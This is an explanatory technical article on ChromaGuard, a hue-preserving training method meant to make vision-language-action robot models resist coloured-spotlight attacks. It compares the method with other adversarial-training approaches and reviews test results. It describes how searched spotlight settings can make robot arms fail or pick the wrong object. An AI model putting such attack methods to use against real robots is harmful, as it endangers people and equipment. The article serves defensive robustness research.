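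Lamps are harder to defend against because they can change even vivid colours. Adding 160 steps of blue light to the red (200, 30, 40) gives (200, 30, 200), which is halfway between red and blue, and a stronger lamp shifts it further towards blue. If the system also compares the colour with the output of a classifier that still recognises the sign's shape, the lamp causes a disagreement instead of a confident wrong answer. That is safer, although an attacker could cause repeated disagreements to keep a vehicle or robot from working.

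A robot told to pick the red ball from a group of balls cannot identify it by shape, so training it to ignore hue would leave it guessing. Under coloured light, it can still compare the balls with each other, because light that falls evenly on a workbench changes each colour channel by roughly the same factor for every object. If the light reduces red to a fifth, a red ball at (200, 30, 40) becomes (40, 30, 40), which no longer looks clearly red, and a blue ball at (30, 40, 200) becomes (6, 40, 200). The first ball still has far more red relative to blue than the second, so a model that compares them can choose correctly. The comparison can fail if an attacker shines a narrow coloured beam on only one ball, in which case the robot needs controlled lighting or another way to tell the balls apart.

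## How is a restriction on features built into the training?

The simplest way to keep colour unperturbed is to exclude it from the alterations that the training program may apply. Watanabe and colleagues did this with hue in ChromaGuard, a training method for VLA models published in July 2026. They wanted a robot to cope with an attacker's spotlight and still tell a red ball from a blue one.

### ChromaGuard's five settings

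Five numbers, φ = (h, s, v, c, γ), describe each alteration, which applies to the whole camera image.

- h rotates every hue by the same angle on the colour wheel.
- s multiplies saturation.
- v multiplies brightness (value).
- c multiplies contrast, which spreads pixel values away from the image's average brightness or pulls them towards it.
- γ sets sharpness. Below 1 it blends the image with a blurred copy, and above 1 it exaggerates edges.

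Watanabe's group started from the default ranges in LeRobot, an open-source toolkit for training robots. They widened three of the ranges as far as they could without turning images almost white or black. They call the result Naive-Aug. ChromaGuard differs from it only in hue.

| Setting | LeRobot default | Naive-Aug | ChromaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | ±18° | ±180° | 0 |
| Saturation factor | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
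| Brightness factor | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.2 to 3 | 0.2 to 3 |
| Contrast factor | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Sharpness factor | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The stated objective has the same form as the one by Mądry and colleagues:

min over w of E [ max over φ in Φ of L(f(T(x; φ)), y) ]

Here x is a camera image, y is the movement a human operator recorded for it, and f is the robot model with weights w. T applies the alteration φ to the image. Φ contains every combination of settings in the ChromaGuard column, so h is always zero. The restriction therefore takes one line of the method, and the rest of the training stays the same.

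### What the settings do to a pixel

When red is the largest of a pixel's three colour values, its hue in degrees is

60 × (G − B) / (R − smaller of G and B)

Similar formulas apply when green or blue is largest. Multiplying all three values by the same factor scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the hue stays the same. Halving the brightness of the red (200, 40, 40) gives (100, 20, 20), a darker red whose hue is still 0 degrees. Shifting the hue of the original red by 120 degrees gives the green (40, 200, 40), a change that Naive-Aug includes but ChromaGuard excludes.

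Adding the same amount to all three values also preserves hue, because it cancels out in both differences. LeRobot makes its colour changes with torchvision, an image-processing library that changes contrast or saturation by mixing each pixel with a grey. This only multiplies the values and adds a constant, so in principle it preserves hue too. Changing sharpness can alter hue, because blurring mixes neighbouring pixels and can put a purple line between a red area and a blue one.

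The formula fails when a colour value exceeds 255, because the program cuts it off at 255. Tripling the orange (200, 100, 40) gives (600, 300, 120), which becomes (255, 255, 120). This shifts the hue from 22.5 to 60 degrees, turning the orange yellow. Tripling the yellow (200, 200, 40) gives the same final colour, so an orange ball and a yellow ball of these colours would look the same, although the instruction still refers to one of them.

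If the program draws the brightness factor evenly from 0.2 to 3, 62% of the draws push a value of 200 past the limit, and 16% make these two balls identical. Real balls have shaded sides, which reach the limit only at higher factors, so the model would keep some information about their colours. An orange a third as bright would never reach the limit.

High saturation factors shift orange the other way. With a factor of 4, torchvision's mixing turns (200, 100, 40) into about (431, 31, −209). Clipping these values to 0–255 gives (255, 31, 0), which has a hue of 7 degrees, almost red.

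Neither effect applies to pure red or pure blue. In (200, 40, 40), green and blue stay equal whatever the factor, so the hue remains 0. This suits the red and blue balls in Watanabe's main task, but a robot that sorts oranges from lemons could lose some of the distinction that fixing h was meant to protect. Watanabe and colleagues say they chose the ranges to avoid whiteout and blackout, and they don't discuss shifts in hue. Cutting off values is partly realistic, since a camera does the same when a lamp overexposes part of the scene.

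A saturation factor of 0 turns every pixel grey, which removes hue. In torchvision's conversion, the red (200, 40, 40) becomes a grey of about 88 and the blue (40, 40, 200) a grey of about 58, so a model could still tell the balls apart by lightness. If the program instead set saturation to zero in HSV, both balls would become (200, 200, 200) and the model could not tell them apart.

When the factor is sampled evenly from 0 to 4, only 2.5% of draws fall below 0.1, and even at 0.1 the red ball is still faintly red (99, 83, 83). Three quarters of the draws are above 1 and make colours more vivid.

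Another default affects how strong the alterations are. A copy of the LeRobot code hosted by D-Robotics, a robotics company, applies at most three of the five changes to each frame, chosen at random. If Watanabe's group kept this limit and dropped hue from the list, each frame would get three of the remaining four changes, and half of the frames would get both the saturation and the brightness change. They don't report whether they kept the limit.

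Even the strongest combination of settings doesn't reproduce the spotlight's effect. ChromaGuard changes the whole image evenly and adds no tint, while the spotlight lights part of the scene and can colour it. The method relies on the model generalising from these uniform changes to the spotlight.

### Random draws in place of a search

The min-max objective calls for the worst φ for each image, but Watanabe and colleagues describe no procedure for finding it. They draw the Naive-Aug settings at random from uniform distributions, and ChromaGuard differs only in its set of allowed settings. They also report that ChromaGuard took no more computation than ordinary augmentation, which would be impossible with a separate search at every step. In their conclusion, they call it a "hue-preserving augmentation strategy". A training step, as run, therefore looks like this:

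1. The program takes a recorded camera image, the instruction and the operator's movement.
2. It draws the saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness factors at random and leaves hue alone.
3. It applies them to the image and keeps the recorded movement as the correct answer.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

This is data augmentation, and the objective it minimises is an average over φ where the stated one has a maximum:

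min over w of E [ L(f(T(x; φ)), y) ], with φ drawn at random from Φ

Training on the average loss and training on the worst-case loss can produce very different models. Suppose the loss is 0.1 for 98% of the settings and 3.0 for the other 2%. The average is about 0.16, so training on it would improve the model little, but an attacker who can choose the setting can cause a loss of 3.0.

Watanabe's group don't explain the choice, but computing time is an obvious reason. Training SmolVLA, the smaller of their two VLA models, for the simulated tasks took about 114 hours on one graphics processor. A ten-step gradient search at every update would need about 11 times as many passes through the network, which would raise the training time to roughly 1,250 hours, or 52 days. The policies for the real robot took about two days each to train and would take about three weeks each with the search.

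The true factor might be higher because SmolVLA keeps the part of the network that processes images frozen. Ordinary training therefore doesn't need to send gradients back through that part, but a search for damaging image settings would need to at every step.

A faster search is possible because there are only four numbers to choose. The program could draw ten random settings for each image, run a forward pass for each, and train on the one with the highest loss. If forward and backward passes take equal time, that is 12 passes where ordinary training needs 2, so training would take about six times as long. Choosing the settings with a single gradient step instead would roughly double the ordinary training time. Watanabe's group didn't report trying either method.

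### Searching over the full range of hue

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues made the opposite choices on both points. Their generalised adversarial training lets the attacker rotate hue by any angle, and it searches for the worst alteration. The attacker can also change saturation and contrast by factors of 0.7 to 1.3, change brightness by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, rotate the image by up to 10 degrees, and change every pixel within the usual norm bound.

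The program applies the six changes to an image one after another, using seven PGD steps to search for the worst setting of each. A hue step is about 64 degrees and a saturation step about 0.11, so a saturation factor that starts at 1.0 reaches its limit of 1.3 in three steps.

The order of the perturbations also matters. On a PGD-trained ImageNet network, attacks combining a hue shift with pixel noise succeeded 72.3% of the time when the hue shift came first and 64.6% when the noise came first. This may be because a hue shift disturbs earlier noise, whereas noise added afterwards is designed for the recoloured image and stays intact. One version of the training applies the perturbations in random order, and another also searches for the worst order.

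Their saturation formula also avoids one of the problems described above. It multiplies saturation in HSV and caps it at its maximum there, so the hue can't change. With a factor of 4, the orange (200, 100, 40) would become (200, 75, 0), which still has a hue of 22.5 degrees. ChromaGuard could do the same for saturation and cap brightness in HSV too.

The table shows how accurate ResNet-50 networks are under different attacks after adversarial training that uses a random order. "Five changes" means all the changes except pixel noise, applied in the worst order the attack could find.

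| Data and training | Clean | Hue alone | Five changes | Five changes and pixel noise | Pixel noise alone (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 87.0% | 70.8% | 21.3% | 3.7% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, generalised | 82.3% | 81.2% | 66.0% | 18.8% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, PGD | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 2.8% | 28.9% |
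| ImageNet, generalised | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 20.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the network with generalised training lost only about one point of accuracy when the attacker could choose any hue, so it hardly used hue. Its clean accuracy was 4.7 points lower than with PGD training, and its accuracy under pixel noise alone was 10.5 points lower. Ignoring hue helps a network recognise ships and horses, but ChromaGuard tries to avoid it because a network needs hue to follow the instruction "pick the red ball".

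The result on ImageNet is weaker. Under the hue attack, the network with generalised training scored 51.0% and the ordinary one 50.9%, so the training gave almost no advantage in absolute accuracy against this attack alone. The training clearly helped when the attacker combined several changes.

Hue shifts fooled both networks more often after PGD training than after ordinary training, counting only images the networks classified correctly before the shift. On CIFAR-10, the hue attack fooled the PGD-trained network on 19.3% of those images and the ordinarily trained network on 14.4%. This agrees with Carletti's finding that adversarially trained networks rely more on colour.

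How much accuracy a model loses by ignoring hue depends on the data. In their *Supplementary Material*, Hsiung and colleagues tested ordinary networks of another design, WideResNet-34, on house numbers and on CIFAR-10. The hue attack lowered accuracy by 2 points on house numbers, where colour doesn't help identify the digit, and by 18 points on CIFAR-10. With generalised training, clean accuracy on house numbers was 93.4%, compared with 90.3% for a model trained with TRADES.

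The supplement also compares searched alterations with random ones. Hsiung's group altered a copy of the CIFAR-10 training images, using random settings in a random order, and then trained on that copy against pixel noise only. The best of three such models scored 47.5% against the five changes, compared with 67.8% for generalised training with the same network design. When pixel noise was added to the attack, the scores fell to 9.8% and 20.1% respectively.

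This is the most direct evidence here that replacing a search with random draws weakens the protection, but it probably overstates the effect for a method like ChromaGuard. The altered copy contained one fixed version of each image, whereas LeRobot alters frames during training, so an image can look different each time. The clean accuracies listed for the three models are also identical to those listed for three unrelated models, which suggests a copying error in that column.

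The search takes a lot of computation. Generalised training took 16 hours on eight graphics processors for the CIFAR-10 network, and 28 hours when it also searched for the worst order. For ImageNet it took about three days on 64 processors, or about 4,600 processor-hours. Both the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs started from networks that already resisted pixel noise, because training from scratch was unstable. A robotics laboratory with one processor could not train a VLA model this way.

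### A separate limit for each feature

ChromaGuard's rule is an extreme case of giving each feature its own limit. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, developed this idea for data in tables, such as the properties of a computer file or a loan application. They replaced the norm bound ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with

‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε

where Ω is a matrix of weights. If Ω has weights only on its diagonal, a feature with a large weight can move only a little, and one with a small weight can move a lot. Suppose ε is 1 and two features have weights 1 and 4. On its own, the first feature can move by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.25.

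Only the projection step of PGD changes. If the search reaches δ = (1.2, 0.4), the weighted change is (1.2, 1.6), whose length is 2, twice the limit. The program then halves δ to (0.6, 0.2), which lies on the boundary.

A mask can exclude features from perturbation altogether. For Windows malware, Erdemir's group found that the attacks they tested, which add bytes to a file without changing what it does, affected only three groups of features. One version of their training therefore perturbs only those groups. This loses no protection against an attacker who adds bytes, because that attacker can't change the masked features. ChromaGuard, by contrast, fixes hue at zero because the task needs it, even though an attacker with a coloured lamp can change it. Protection against a tinted scene then has to come from whatever else the model learns.

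Another version does the opposite of ChromaGuard and lets the attacker move a feature further the more closely it correlates with the correct answer. The reasoning is that attackers will target the features that most affect the classifier's decision. For the two balls, this rule would give hue the widest range. The rule works for tabular data as long as a harmful file stays harmful when its recorded properties change, but recolouring a ball changes the correct answer.

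A third version accounts for features that vary together, such as a person's age and number of dependants. It measures the size of a change relative to how the features vary among harmless examples, so changes that break the usual pattern use up more of the limit. The next table compares training under this version with training under uniform limits, both at the same average size of change. The last column is the share of attacked malicious examples that the model still caught.

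| Data and attack | Training | Clean accuracy | Still caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, EvadeML | Ordinary | 99.5% | 11.1% |
| PDF malware, EvadeML | Uniform limits | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| PDF malware, EvadeML | Non-uniform limits | 97.8% | 92.9% |
| Spam accounts, FGSM | Uniform limits | 86.5% | 40.2% |
| Spam accounts, FGSM | Non-uniform limits | 87.6% | 81.3% |
| Spam accounts, DeepFool | Uniform limits | 86.5% | 53.2% |
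| Spam accounts, DeepFool | Non-uniform limits | 87.6% | 88.8% |

EvadeML alters working malicious PDF files, so the test against it is the closest to a real attack. Non-uniform limits improved protection in that test by 5.5 points without lowering clean accuracy. The gains on spam were larger, but they depended on the size of the changes allowed in training. When Erdemir and colleagues allowed changes 50% larger, the gap under FGSM halved, with uniform limits catching 74.4% of spam and non-uniform limits 94.5%.

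These results show that the shape of the perturbation set can matter as much as its size, but not how to choose the shape for images, where a limit on one pixel means little without limits on its neighbours. Erdemir's group also made the set depend on the example by altering only malicious ones. A robot's training could similarly allow hue changes only when the instruction names no colour. The training images would then have altered hues for "pick the ball on the left" and true hues for "pick the red ball". None of the methods described here does this.

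### Changing the search and keeping the set

*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2020) also aims to preserve meaning, but it changes the search objective instead of holding any feature fixed. It keeps the standard norm bound of 8/255.

Lee's group was concerned that a search against an already robust model tends to draw features of another class into the picture. With a bound of 32/255, their examples changed class completely. For example, a ship became an aeroplane. At 16/255 the pictures were often ambiguous, and at 8/255 they kept their label but sometimes looked mixed. The group judged this by looking at examples and did not run a study with human viewers.

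An ordinary search always aims to lower the probability of the correct class. Lee and colleagues instead use a label-smoothed loss, whose target gives the true class a weight of 1 − α and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. They argue that this steers the search towards pixels that all classes share.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation of the effect. With ten classes and α = 0.3, the loss is lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and divides the rest evenly. The loss is 1.27 there, 1.35 at a probability of 0.5, and 1.42 at 0.9. If the model is at 0.5, the search raises the loss by lowering the model's confidence further, as in an ordinary attack. If it is at 0.9, the nearest way to raise the loss is to increase its confidence, so the search makes images that the model already classifies confidently easier to classify. This fits the team's observation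 that with α = 1 accuracy was higher under attack than on unaltered images.

The experiments used WideResNet-34-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two existing methods, TRADES and MART, and then replaced the search for adversarial perturbations in each method. MART penalises changes in the model's answer more heavily on images where the model is unsure. The CW column shows results against a version of PGD with a different loss.

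| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.4% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| TRADES | 86.0% | 57.3% | 54.4% |
| TRADES with the new search | 84.6% | 58.2% | 55.0% |
| MART | 83.7% | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| MART with the new search | 81.9% | 59.6% | 51.6% |

Accuracy against PGD rose by about one point, while clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 1.8 points. The MART version also lost 1.7 points against CW, so part of its gain may be specific to PGD. Lee and colleagues didn't report results under AutoAttack, which would be a better test of such small differences. On CIFAR-100, the new search improved MART on every measure, including clean accuracy, which rose from 58.6% to 60.3%.

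A separate experiment supports their main idea better. They applied the new search to plain PGD training with three bounds and tested every model at 8/255. The best α was 0 for a training bound of 4/255, 0.2 for 8/255 and 0.4 for 16/255. Softening the search therefore helped more at larger bounds, which give the attacker more room to change the picture's meaning. Too much softening ruins the training. With α = 1 and a bound of 8/255, the model scored 32% on clean images and 0% under attack.

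A softened search is a poor fit for coloured light because it relies only on the model's confidence, which doesn't show which feature determines the correct answer. If the model already ignores hue, its confidence won't change when a red ball turns blue. Fixing hue by hand requires someone who knows the task, but it works even when the model hasn't learned that hue matters.

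## Does hue-preserving training hold up against physical attacks?

Watanabe and colleagues tested ChromaGuard, their hue-preserving training, on a robot arm under a real spotlight. With one of their two robot models, the arm picked the ball of the right colour in nearly nine out of ten trials while the lamp was on. With the other, its choice of colour was about at chance. In their earlier simulations, a simpler defence had seemed to be enough.

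### The simulated spotlight

The simulations used LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks for robot arms, and SmolVLA, the smaller of the two models. Watanabe's group ran 500 attempts on each of three task suites in each condition. The group trained one SmolVLA model on unaltered recordings and another with Naive-Aug, the augmentation that varies every colour setting, including hue.

A search program tried 300 spotlight settings to find a harmful one, scoring each by how far the arm strayed from its usual path and whether the task failed. The table shows the share of tasks completed. For the greyscale column, the researchers removed the colour from the test images and used no spotlight.

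| Suite | Training | Ordinary light | Random spotlight | Searched spotlight | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Undefended | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | All colour changes | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | Undefended | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0% | 10% |
| LIBERO-Object | All colour changes | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | Undefended | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |
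| LIBERO-10 | All colour changes | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 47.8% |

The searched spotlight defeated the undefended model completely. On LIBERO-10, which has the longest tasks, it made the arm stray up to 115.5 centimetres from its normal path. OpenVLA, a larger public model, did little better. Its success rate fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on LIBERO-Spatial and from 64.8% to 11.2% on LIBERO-Object.

Other VLA models handle lighting changes much better. Under non-adversarial lighting changes in simulation, *MambaAct* (2026) reports success rates of 8.1% for OpenVLA, 88.7% for a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned by a different method, and 95.2% for MambaAct itself. A spotlight optimized to cause failure might still defeat the more robust models, but the need for a special defence clearly depends on the model.

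The model trained on all colour changes seemed well protected, doing about as well under the spotlight as in ordinary light, and the only visible loss was about 8 points on LIBERO-10. But on two of the three suites, the spotlight settings found by search did slightly less harm to this model than random ones. A search aimed at the defended model should find settings at least as harmful as random ones, unless light hardly affects the model. The paper doesn't make clear whether the group repeated the search against the defended model, so these scores may measure its resistance to a spotlight chosen for a different model.

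### The greyscale test

The greyscale column suggests that the model resisted the light by ignoring colour. On LIBERO-Object, the model trained on all colour changes scored 89.8% with colour and 90.5% without it, while the undefended model fell from 89.4% to 10%. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the training taught the model to treat colour as noise and rely on shape and position. LIBERO tasks rarely involve two objects that differ only in colour, so ignoring colour doesn't lower scores there.

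This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test shows. A high greyscale score shows that the model doesn't need colour for these tasks, but the model might still use colour when a task requires it. Its training had included images with almost no saturation, so grey pictures were familiar. Hue-preserving training varies saturation over the same range, so it might also produce a model that passes the greyscale test, but the group's simulation and greyscale results don't include the hue-preserving model. The undefended model's collapse is equally ambiguous, because its training had included no grey images and any unfamiliar input might have caused the collapse.

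### Red ball or blue ball

To answer this question, Watanabe's group used a task that depends on colour. A small six-jointed arm had one camera facing it and another on its wrist. A red ball and a blue ball of the same shape lay in two of four marked positions, and the instruction named the one to pick. A person operated the arm by remote control to record 240 demonstrations, covering all 12 ways of placing the two balls.

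For the attack, the group searched in simulation for harmful spotlights, allowing only red, green and blue light. They tried several candidates on the real arm and kept the most effective. The table shows SmolVLA's success rates, each based on 80 trials.

| Training | No attack | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All colour changes | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Hue-preserving | 95.0% | 88.8% |

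Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of hue, and the difference is far too large to be chance. Under the spotlight, the 95% Wilson interval is 80.0% to 94.0% for hue-preserving training and 27.7% to 48.5% for training on all colour changes.

An earlier version of the paper reported 40 trials per figure and the share of failures in which the arm took the wrong ball. Each cell below lists the resulting counts of successes, wrong balls and other failures, such as missed grasps.

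| Training | No attack | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 31 / 1 / 8 | 11 / 7 / 22 |
| All colour changes | 19 / 18 / 3 | 16 / 20 / 4 |
| Hue-preserving | 39 / 0 / 1 | 37 / 2 / 1 |

Without any attack, the model trained on all colour changes took the right ball 19 times and the wrong one 18 times. The min-max calculation for two balls predicted this guessing. The result also confirms that the model had stopped using colour, which the greyscale test could only suggest.

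The spotlight made the undefended robot fail mostly in ways unrelated to colour, with 22 such failures and 7 wrong choices of ball. Both kinds of training nearly eliminated the failures unrelated to colour, but only hue-preserving training also kept the choice of ball reliable.

The model with hue-preserving training also scored 16 points higher than the undefended model without an attack, probably because the altered images added to a training set of only 240 recordings.

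### One ball, and two similar colours

In a simpler task, the arm had to put a single red ball into a black bin, which it could do without using colour. The spotlight cut undefended SmolVLA's success rate from 70% to 0%. With either kind of training, SmolVLA succeeded 80% of the time without the spotlight and 70% with it.

Each score comes from only 20 trials, so equal scores don't show that the two methods are equally robust. Fourteen successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 48% to 86%. Surprisingly, the hue-preserving model scored higher under attack on the harder two-ball task than on the single-ball task. The most likely reason is that the group recorded only 50 training demonstrations for the single ball.

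In a third task, the robot had to tell red from pink. These colors differ mainly in saturation and brightness, the two properties that hue-preserving training varies most. Each figure comes from 40 trials with SmolVLA.

| Training | No attack | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 65.0% | 20.0% |
| All colour changes | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Hue-preserving | 82.5% | 72.5% |

Although its training varied saturation, the model distinguished red from pink better than the undefended model did, probably because each alteration applies to the whole image, so both objects change together. For example, doubling the saturation turns a red of (200, 40, 40) into (255, 0, 0) and a pink of (220, 140, 150) into about (255, 115, 135). The pink is still much paler than the red, and a model that compares the two can learn this.

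A spotlight can fall more strongly on one object than on the other, and the training does not simulate this. Without the spotlight, the hue-preserving model picked the wrong colour in 3 of 40 trials. With it, the number rose to 11, and the model had no other failures. The training had made the model's movement robust, but the spotlight could still make it confuse similar colours.

### Which settings matter

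Watanabe's group then removed parts of the method one at a time. Each variant keeps hue and one other property fixed, except the narrow version, which varies saturation and brightness only within the LeRobot defaults. The task again used the red and blue balls, with 40 trials for each variant and 80 for the full method.

| Version of hue-preserving training | No attack | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
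| Full method | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| Saturation also fixed | 92.5% | 87.5% |
| Contrast also fixed | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| Sharpness also fixed | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| Brightness also fixed | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Narrow ranges | 82.5% | 45.0% |

None of these models took the wrong ball when the lamp was off, which supports the claim that keeping hue fixed is enough to preserve the use of colour. The narrow version got fewer than half its trials right under attack, so wide ranges matter for resisting the lamp.

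A version that varies only brightness, contrast and sharpness, without saturation, scored 87.5%, practically the same as the full method. Saturation changes can shift an orange almost to red, so an engineer who worries about confusing the two colors could drop these changes and probably lose little.

The result for sharpness is harder to explain. Holding sharpness fixed during training lowered the score under attack by 26 points, although a spotlight has no obvious connection with sharpness and the full method varies it only within the default range. A gap this large is unlikely to come from chance variation across 40 trials. It could come from differences between training runs, since two runs with the same settings can produce models of different quality, and the group don't report repeating any runs. Until someone repeats them, the order of the variants in the middle of the table is uncertain.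 The drops for brightness and narrow ranges are easier to believe, since a lamp mainly changes how bright things look.

### The second model

The group ran the same trials with π0.5, a larger VLA model. With hue-preserving training, it chose the right ball in 51.3% of 80 trials without an attack and 55.0% under the spotlight. The Wilson intervals, 40.5% to 61.9% and 44.1% to 65.4%, both contain 50%, the rate a robot would get by grasping either ball at random and never dropping it.

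In the earlier 40 trials without the lamp, this model succeeded 22 times and took the wrong ball the other 18 times. It handled the balls perfectly but ignored the colour in the instruction. The undefended π0.5 wasn't much better at choosing: it succeeded 19 times, took the wrong ball 14 times and failed in other ways 7 times.

Watanabe and colleagues plausibly attribute the mistake to π0.5's original training data, since the undefended model made it too. π0.5 also receives smaller images than SmolVLA, 224 pixels square compared with 512, though the colour of a ball should survive the reduction. Whatever the cause, training can't preserve an ability that the model doesn't have, so the only evidence that the method protects the use of colour comes from SmolVLA.

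π0.5 does support the narrower claim about movement. In the single-ball task, the spotlight cut its undefended success rate from 75% to 30%, whereas with hue-preserving training the rate was 70% without the lamp and 75% with it. Training on all colour changes did just as well, with 75% in both conditions.

Results can also drift widely between rounds of testing. In the first 40 trials under the spotlight, the hue-preserving π0.5 succeeded 28 times (70%). Over 80 trials, it succeeded 44 times. If the 80 include the first 40, the second round had only 16 successes in 40 trials (40%). Chance alone seldom causes a 30-point gap between two rounds of that size, so something in the room or the set-up may have changed.

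### Coloured light

The main objection in principle to hue-preserving training is that a coloured lamp changes hue, while the training examples contain no hue shifts except as a side effect of clipping.

Coloured light acts roughly like a separate multiplier, or gain, on each colour channel. Suppose a bluish lamp, once the camera has adjusted its exposure, multiplies red by 0.6, green by 0.6 and blue by 1.4. The red (200, 40, 40) becomes (120, 24, 56), and its hue in degrees is

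60 × (24 − 56) / (120 − 24) = −20

which is 340 degrees on the colour wheel. Training on hue shifts of up to 18 degrees, the LeRobot default, would almost have covered this change.

For this red, the formula simplifies to a shift of 15 × (r − 1) degrees towards blue when the blue gain is r times the red and green gains. In the example, r is 1.4/0.6, or 2.33, so the hue moves 20 degrees. To bring the ball to 300 degrees, halfway between red and blue, r would have to be 5. The blue ball keeps its hue under the same lamp, so in the example the two hues remain 100 degrees apart and a model can still distinguish the balls.

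The red and blue balls therefore leave a wide safety margin that some other pairs of colours don't. Under a reddish lamp with gains of 1.4, 0.6 and 0.6, the orange (200, 100, 40) becomes (255, 60, 24) after clipping. Its hue drops from 22.5 degrees to about 9, close to red. A robot told to pick the orange ball and leave the red one would have a much smaller difference in hue to work with. Watanabe's group didn't test such a pair.

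They also left the cameras' automatic white balance on, which may have removed part of the colour before the image reached the model. White balance estimates the colour of the light and adjusts the three colour channels to cancel it. A simple version assumes that the scene is grey on average and divides each channel by its average over the picture.

Suppose the bluish lamp above lights half of a scene that is grey on average.

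1. The average gains over the picture are 0.8 for red, 0.8 for green and 1.2 for blue.
2. Dividing by these turns the lit red ball from (120, 24, 56) into about (150, 30, 47), with a hue of 352 degrees. The shift is now 8 degrees instead of 20.
3. A red ball outside the beam goes from (200, 40, 40) to about (250, 50, 33), a shift of 5 degrees in the opposite direction.

White balance could explain why the hue-preserving model coped with coloured light without having trained on it. But the model's advantage over the undefended one must have another cause, because both used the same cameras and the undefended model failed in nearly four out of five trials. Repeating the trials with white balance switched off would show how much of the 88.8% depends on the camera.

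The choice of lamps may also have helped. The simulated search covered every hue, but on the real arm the attacker had only red, green and blue. The 80 trials under the spotlight did not test purple or yellow light, or two lamps of different colours. The lamp did affect colour to some degree, since the undefended SmolVLA went from 1 wrong ball to 7 in the first 40 trials.

*What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019) reports that white balance errors in photographs reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers by about 6%. Correcting the white balance of both training and test images gave some of the best results, as did training on images with realistic errors. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) adds that the usual image alterations imitate these errors poorly, so its author developed one for this purpose.

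Hue-preserving training could include coloured light in a similar way. *FreeCHROMA* (2026), a paper on replacing video backgrounds, multiplies each colour channel by its own random gain during training to imitate changes in white balance. For a robot, an engineer could limit the ratio between gains to 2.5, which would shift the red ball by at most 22.5 degrees towards blue. The model would then train on tinted scenes in which red and blue never swap. The experiments compare only a hue shift of zero with shifts of up to 180 degrees, so they don't show whether a limited shift would work better than either.

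### How hard was the attack?

Watanabe and colleagues keep the lamp's settings fixed across all trials and acknowledge that they haven't tested changing light or attacks that adapt to the robot's behaviour. They also describe their attack and defence as tools for exposing a weakness in VLA models rather than as finished products. They don't report searching for the spotlight that most harms the hue-preserving model. Its 88.8% success rate is therefore for one strong lamp, and another lamp might do more damage.

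Zhong and colleagues retrained two road-sign classifiers with a random shadow on every training image, because searching for the worst shadow each time would have taken too long. This resembles hue-preserving training, since shadows leave colour nearly unchanged. The researchers then repeated their search for harmful shadows against the retrained classifiers, using digital images.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack failed, before | Attack failed, after |
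|---|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | 99.63% | 99.56% | 1.73% | 40.93% |
| German signs | 99.00% | 98.91% | 9.53% | 25.57% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and attacks became harder. On American signs, a successful attack took about 850 attempts on average, up from 91. But a new search still found a damaging shadow for 59% of the American signs and 74% of the German ones. Random training helped, but much less than a test with only the old shadows would probably have suggested.

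The hue-preserving model might lose less than the sign classifiers did, because one lamp has to work for many arrangements of the balls, while the shadow search chose a new shadow for each picture. Testing this would require a new search. In the earlier simulations, each search took between 4 and 14 hours on one graphics processor, less than the two days it took to train each SmolVLA model for the real arm.

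The trials also didn't include a model trained on worst-case alterations found by a search, as in PGD training, so it is unknown whether such training would raise the 88.8% or lower clean accuracy. The group didn't test stickers or patches either, and changing the brightness and contrast of the whole picture doesn't imitate an object that covers part of it.

### Other tests of restricted training

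As of October 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of these trials, and there seem to be no other physical tests of hue-preserving training against an attack. The most closely related work restricts colour changes for other reasons.

During training, *RoboMP-DINOv2* (Qi and Yang, 2026) recolours the object to be handled in one random colour and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so that the robot can still react to, say, an indicator light. In seven simulated settings with object colours the robot had never seen, the method averaged 72.5% success, compared with 35.1% for the best of the other colour-randomised methods. The tests involved no attacker and no real robot.

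Qi and Yang's restriction is the opposite of ChromaGuard's, which protects the colour of the object itself. If applied to both the red and the blue ball, their method would paint them the same colour and make the instruction impossible to follow. Which colours to protect depends on the task, so neither rule works for every task.

Another approach changes the instruction along with the colour. *ReShoot* (2026) describes a program that redraws recorded demonstrations, for example turning the target cube blue and naming blue in the instruction. The training label stays correct, and the model learns the colour from the altered picture instead of learning to ignore it. The researchers tested this on real robots, including a task with a distracting second object, but not under attack. In principle, engineers could vary hue freely this way, though they would have to produce new images and instructions.

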